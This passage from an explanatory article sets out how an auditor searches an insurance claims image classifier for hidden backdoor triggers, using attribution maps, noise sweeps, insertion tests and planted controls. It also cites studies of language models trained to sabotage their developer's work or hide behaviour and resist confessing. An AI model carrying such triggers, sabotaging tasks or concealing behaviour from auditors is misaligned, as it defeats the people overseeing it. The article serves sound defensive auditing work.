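They also assume independent inputs. The insurer first offers 6,000 photographs, four from each of 1,500 claims. If a repair shop's software adds something to its pictures, it probably adds it to all four, so Kaur effectively has 1,500 observations and a 22 per cent chance that none contains the trigger. When inputs from the same source are only partly alike, she divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inputs per source and ρ is their correlation. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 6,000 photographs count as 2,400. Noisy copies of a photograph don't add to the count either. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*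 (2026) treats all repeated samples from one test item as a single observation for the same reason.

She therefore asks for one photograph from each of 6,000 claims. At a rate of one in 1,000, she can expect about six to contain the trigger, and the chance that none do is 0.25 per cent.

### Keeping the unaveraged scores

The model is a ResNet-50, whose last layer before the answer has 2,048 channels. Each channel's contribution to the lead of "pay" over "refer" is its average activation times the difference between its weights for the two answers. These contributions, plus a constant, add up to the lead exactly. Storing them for every photograph takes 12.3 million numbers, or about 49 megabytes, so there is no reason to keep only the means.

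Pixel maps need more space. Raw maps for 6,000 photographs take 3.6 gigabytes, and 50 noisy copies of each would take 180 gigabytes. Instead, she can save the random seeds for the noise and recompute any copy she needs.

Suppose one channel adds 8 points on seven photographs and nothing on the rest. Its mean is 0.009, which ranks it 1,412th among the channels. Its 99th percentile is zero, because seven photographs are far fewer than 1 per cent of the pool. Its 99.9th percentile is 8, which ranks it third. To detect a trigger, the quantile has to be about as extreme as the trigger is rare, so it makes sense to look at several quantiles.

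A real audit shows what the mean can cost. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tool tested the models and scored about 2,100 transcripts for bad behaviour. The average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The scores of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, though, and a human auditor who read the highest-scoring ones identified all five models correctly within two hours. (The harmless models also behaved worse than the company's released model. Against that model, the averages would have been enough.)

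In the insurance case, 25 channels have a 99.9th percentile above the limit the auditor set in advance. She takes the top photographs from these channels, removes duplicates, and clusters the remaining 140 instead of all 6,000. With two clusters, k-means would isolate seven photographs among 6,000 only if they lay about 23 times the typical spread away from the others. Among 140, about 3.5 times is enough, although photographs chosen for their extreme scores may also vary more.

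She gets 12 groups. In ten of them, the model is responding to severe damage, and it changes its answer when she paints over the damage. The other two groups are nine photographs with an orange date printed by the camera and seven with nothing visible in common.

### Sweeping the noise scale

For each of the 140 photographs, she computes the raw gradient for "pay" and SmoothGrad maps at six noise scales. The table shows why one scale isn't enough. It gives the slope with unlimited samples for the two triggers from the earlier calculations, both with a width of 0.05. The exact-match trigger has nine pixels and is 0.05 away from a perfect match. The threshold trigger is 0.15 past its threshold.

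| Noise scale σ | Exact-match trigger | Threshold trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 12A | 0.09A |
| 0.01 | 10A | 0.10A |
| 0.02 | 5.7A | 0.15A |
| 0.05 | 0.34A | 0.59A |
| 0.10 | 0.003A | 1.5A |
| 0.15 | 0.00006A | 1.6A |
| 0.30 | practically 0 | 1.2A |

At the usual σ of 0.15, the auditor would see the threshold trigger but miss the exact-match one. At 0.02 it would be the other way round. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of σ as a trade-off between locality and stability, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger's width has no basis for choosing a value.

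It helps to draw the noise once and rescale it for each σ, so that differences between the maps come from the noise scale rather than new random draws. With 50 copies per scale, the sweep takes 301 gradient computations per photograph, or about 42,000 for the 140 photographs, compared with 1.8 million for the whole pool.

In the nine photographs with a printed date, the date is bright on the map at every noise scale. In the other seven, the map at a noise scale of 0.15 shows only the car. An auditor who had used only the default setting would be investigating the date.

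### Looking at what smoothing removed

She next subtracts the smoothed map from the raw map. The difference contains the speckle and any sharp mechanism that smoothing removed, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a single photograph. Suppose a faint mark of 3 by 3 pixels stands two standard deviations above the speckle. A photograph 224 pixels on a side has about 5,500 patches of that size, and if the speckle follows a bell curve, about 125 of them will reach the same level by chance.

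Averaging over the photographs helps here because the speckle differs from one to the next, while software would put its mark in the same place every time. She averages the absolute differences over the seven photographs and finds one patch in the lower left corner at 5.3 standard deviations. The chance that any patch would reach that value by luck is about 1 in 3,000. Averaging over noisy copies had removed the mark because the noise broke the match, but the mark is intact in all seven photographs.

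The subtraction fails for a perfect match, where both slopes are zero. The variance over noisy copies (VarGrad) can still reveal such a trigger, but only at a small noise scale. For the nine-pixel trigger, the square root of the variance falls from 3.7A per pixel at σ = 0.02 to 0.018A at σ = 0.15. She needs integrated gradients if the trigger is so saturated that no noise scale reaches the steep part. Their completeness check also detects some missed jumps.

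### Removing and inserting the suspect

A bright patch on a map is only a lead, so the auditor tests it by changing the photographs and checking whether the model's answer changes. She paints over the mark where it occurs, copies it into 200 photographs for which the model had answered "refer", and does the same with the printed date. For comparison, she inserts random patterns of the same size in the same places.

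| Test | Nine-pixel mark | Printed date |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the photographs that have it | 6 of 7 change to "refer" | 0 of 9 change |
| Inserted into 200 other photographs | 178 change to "pay" | 3 change to "pay" |
| Random pattern inserted instead | 2 change to "pay" | 4 change to "pay" |

The model approves payment because the cars are wrecked, not because of the date. All nine photographs came from one assessor who has an old camera and is sent only to wrecked cars. The map highlighted the date anyway, much as the maps in Clark and colleagues' experiment highlighted watermarks that the networks had never learned to use.

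The test should both insert and remove the mark, because either step alone can miss a backdoor. If a backdoor needs the mark together with something else, inserting the mark alone will do nothing, but removing it when both are present will change the answer. If a photograph contains two copies of the mark, removing one may do nothing, but inserting one into another photograph will trigger the backdoor.

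The mark changes 89 per cent of answers, which passes the 85 per cent limit that Adebayo and colleagues used to pick clear-cut test cases. That limit is too strict for an audit, since a trick that works on a third of claims would still be worth a lot to a repair shop. The comparison with random patterns is the better guide.

The 200 photographs must come from claims that played no part in the search, or the auditor may merely confirm a coincidence she selected. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured this risk for a method that searches for prompt features associated with a language model's errors. When the errors were shuffled so that any association would be false, the method still found at least one in 22.6 per cent of trials in one setting. Checking the findings on held-out data reduced this to 8.4 per cent.

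### Planted triggers and sound models

If the audit had found nothing, the insurer would want to know whether it could have found anything. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) argues that nobody can interpret a negative audit until a positive control has shown that the test can be passed. In their own first attempt, the researchers tested whether adding a certain vector to a language model's internal activity changed its behaviour more than adding other vectors did. They compared it with 100 vectors from each of three families and required a p-value below 0.01. But after correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed. They then increased the number to 320 per family.

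In a backdoor audit, the positive control is a planted trigger. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the insurer's model on photographs with marks of her own. To make a narrow trigger, she adds correctly labelled photographs with slightly wrong versions of the mark. She measures each trigger's width by adding noise until the trigger stops working, then stamps it on six of the 6,000 photographs. A colleague who doesn't know the marks runs the whole procedure, including the clustering and the insertion tests. The colleague succeeds only by finding the planted mark, because each copy may also contain the original backdoor.

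The negative control is a set of models that she has trained herself from clean data, on which every confirmed trigger is a false alarm. Suppose she uses 20 models of each kind and compares the full procedure with one that ranks channels by their mean:

| Result | Mean only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant planted triggers found | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Narrow planted triggers found | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
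| Leads to check per sound model | 2 | 10 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Kaur's formula turns these counts into a weight for a clean result. If the procedure flags a share q₁ of backdoored models and a share q₀ of sound ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

For tolerant triggers, this factor is 0.15/0.95, or 0.16. An insurer who had put the chance of such a backdoor at 10 per cent should lower it to 1.7 per cent. For narrow triggers the factor is 0.47, and 10 per cent falls only to 5 per cent. If a procedure flagged models without backdoors as often as models with them, a clean result would not change the insurer's estimate, even if the procedure caught most backdoors. Rates estimated from twenty models are rough, since 17 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.

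The measured rate applies to triggers like the planted ones in models like the tested one. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit for whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. With planted exposure and ten training runs for each of four training mixtures, the effect was clear in one small model but not in another, whose results varied about four times as much between runs. The method of planting also affects the rate, so an auditor who plants only easy triggers will overestimate how well her procedure works. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best auditing tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of investigations when the models had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. Its advantage largely disappeared when the models had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training.

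She should also run a positive control on the same copy of the model she audits, to catch mundane errors such as software loading the wrong weights. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which tests sequence models for leaks from later positions to earlier ones, accepts a clean verdict only if the control passes on the same loaded checkpoint. On the paper's own model, the test located all 16 injected faults.

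Official guidance covers only part of this. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming in AI models for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In January 2026 the American standards institute published a draft on automated benchmark tests, which it presented in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which recommends calculating statistical power to choose the number of test items and using worst-case statistics to assess risk. But it doesn't cover red-teaming or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so an auditor looking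 for a backdoor has to adapt the advice.

### What unsmoothed scores cost

The full procedure finds far more triggers than the mean does, but it also produces five times as many leads on a sound model because it checks more scores. If a harmless score has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the limit, the expected number of false candidates is 0.002 among the 2,048 channel means and 12 among the 12.3 million separate scores.

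Raising the limit would remove these, but also the weaker triggers. Keeping a loose limit for the search and a strict one for the insertion test usually works better, because that test takes little compute. Twelve groups with 200 insertions and 200 comparisons each take 4,800 runs of the model, which is less than one pass through the pool. A person's time is scarcer, since looking through 140 photographs at five minutes each takes nearly 12 hours.

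Some false alarms will remain even after a strict test. The flagged model that has no backdoor might have learned that tow-truck stickers go with expensive damage, so inserting a sticker would change its answer. The insurer would still want to fix that rule, even though nobody planted it.

### What the audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the features and any processing of the scores, the baseline, how features are perturbed, and the path or sampling design. The other five items are the method's mathematical guarantees, the number of samples with their seeds and variance, a check that the map changes when the weights are randomised, measures of fidelity and stability, and known failure modes. Their worked examples show that a short paragraph can cover the checklist.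 For integrated gradients, one entry reports 200 steps and an error below 1 per cent compared with 2,000 steps.

The items on processing and stability matter especially here. The first requires researchers to state whether they smoothed, aggregated, clipped or took absolute values of the scores, because any of these steps can hide a trigger. The stability measure needs a comment beside it, since smoothing can make a map stable by removing the trigger.

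The checklist is for explanations of predictions, so it doesn't cover how well a whole audit detects backdoors. Kaur's template for reporting clean results fills much of that gap, with entries for the unit of observation, the effective sample size and the rates measured on controls. For the insurer's model, the main entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Score for "pay" minus score for "refer" in the channel screen; score for "pay" in the pixel maps |
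| Noise | Gaussian, σ from 0.01 to 0.30, 50 copies per scale, seeds attached |
| Signs | Kept during averaging over copies; absolute values only when combining differences across photographs |
| Combining photographs | 99.9th percentile for each channel, then 12 clusters |
| Sample | 6,000 claims, one photograph each |
| Planted triggers found | 17 of 20 tolerant, 11 of 20 narrow, each on six photographs |
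| False alarms | 1 of 20 sound models |
| Leads rejected | Printed date: 0 of 9 removals and 3 of 200 insertions changed the answer |
| Blind spots | Triggers in fewer than about 1 in 2,000 claims; narrow triggers in nearly half of the control runs |

The auditor should include the unaveraged channel scores and the seeds with the report, so that anyone who later suspects a different trigger can combine the scores differently without repeating the audit. The International Network likewise advises evaluators to keep full logs, since summary statistics are not enough on their own.
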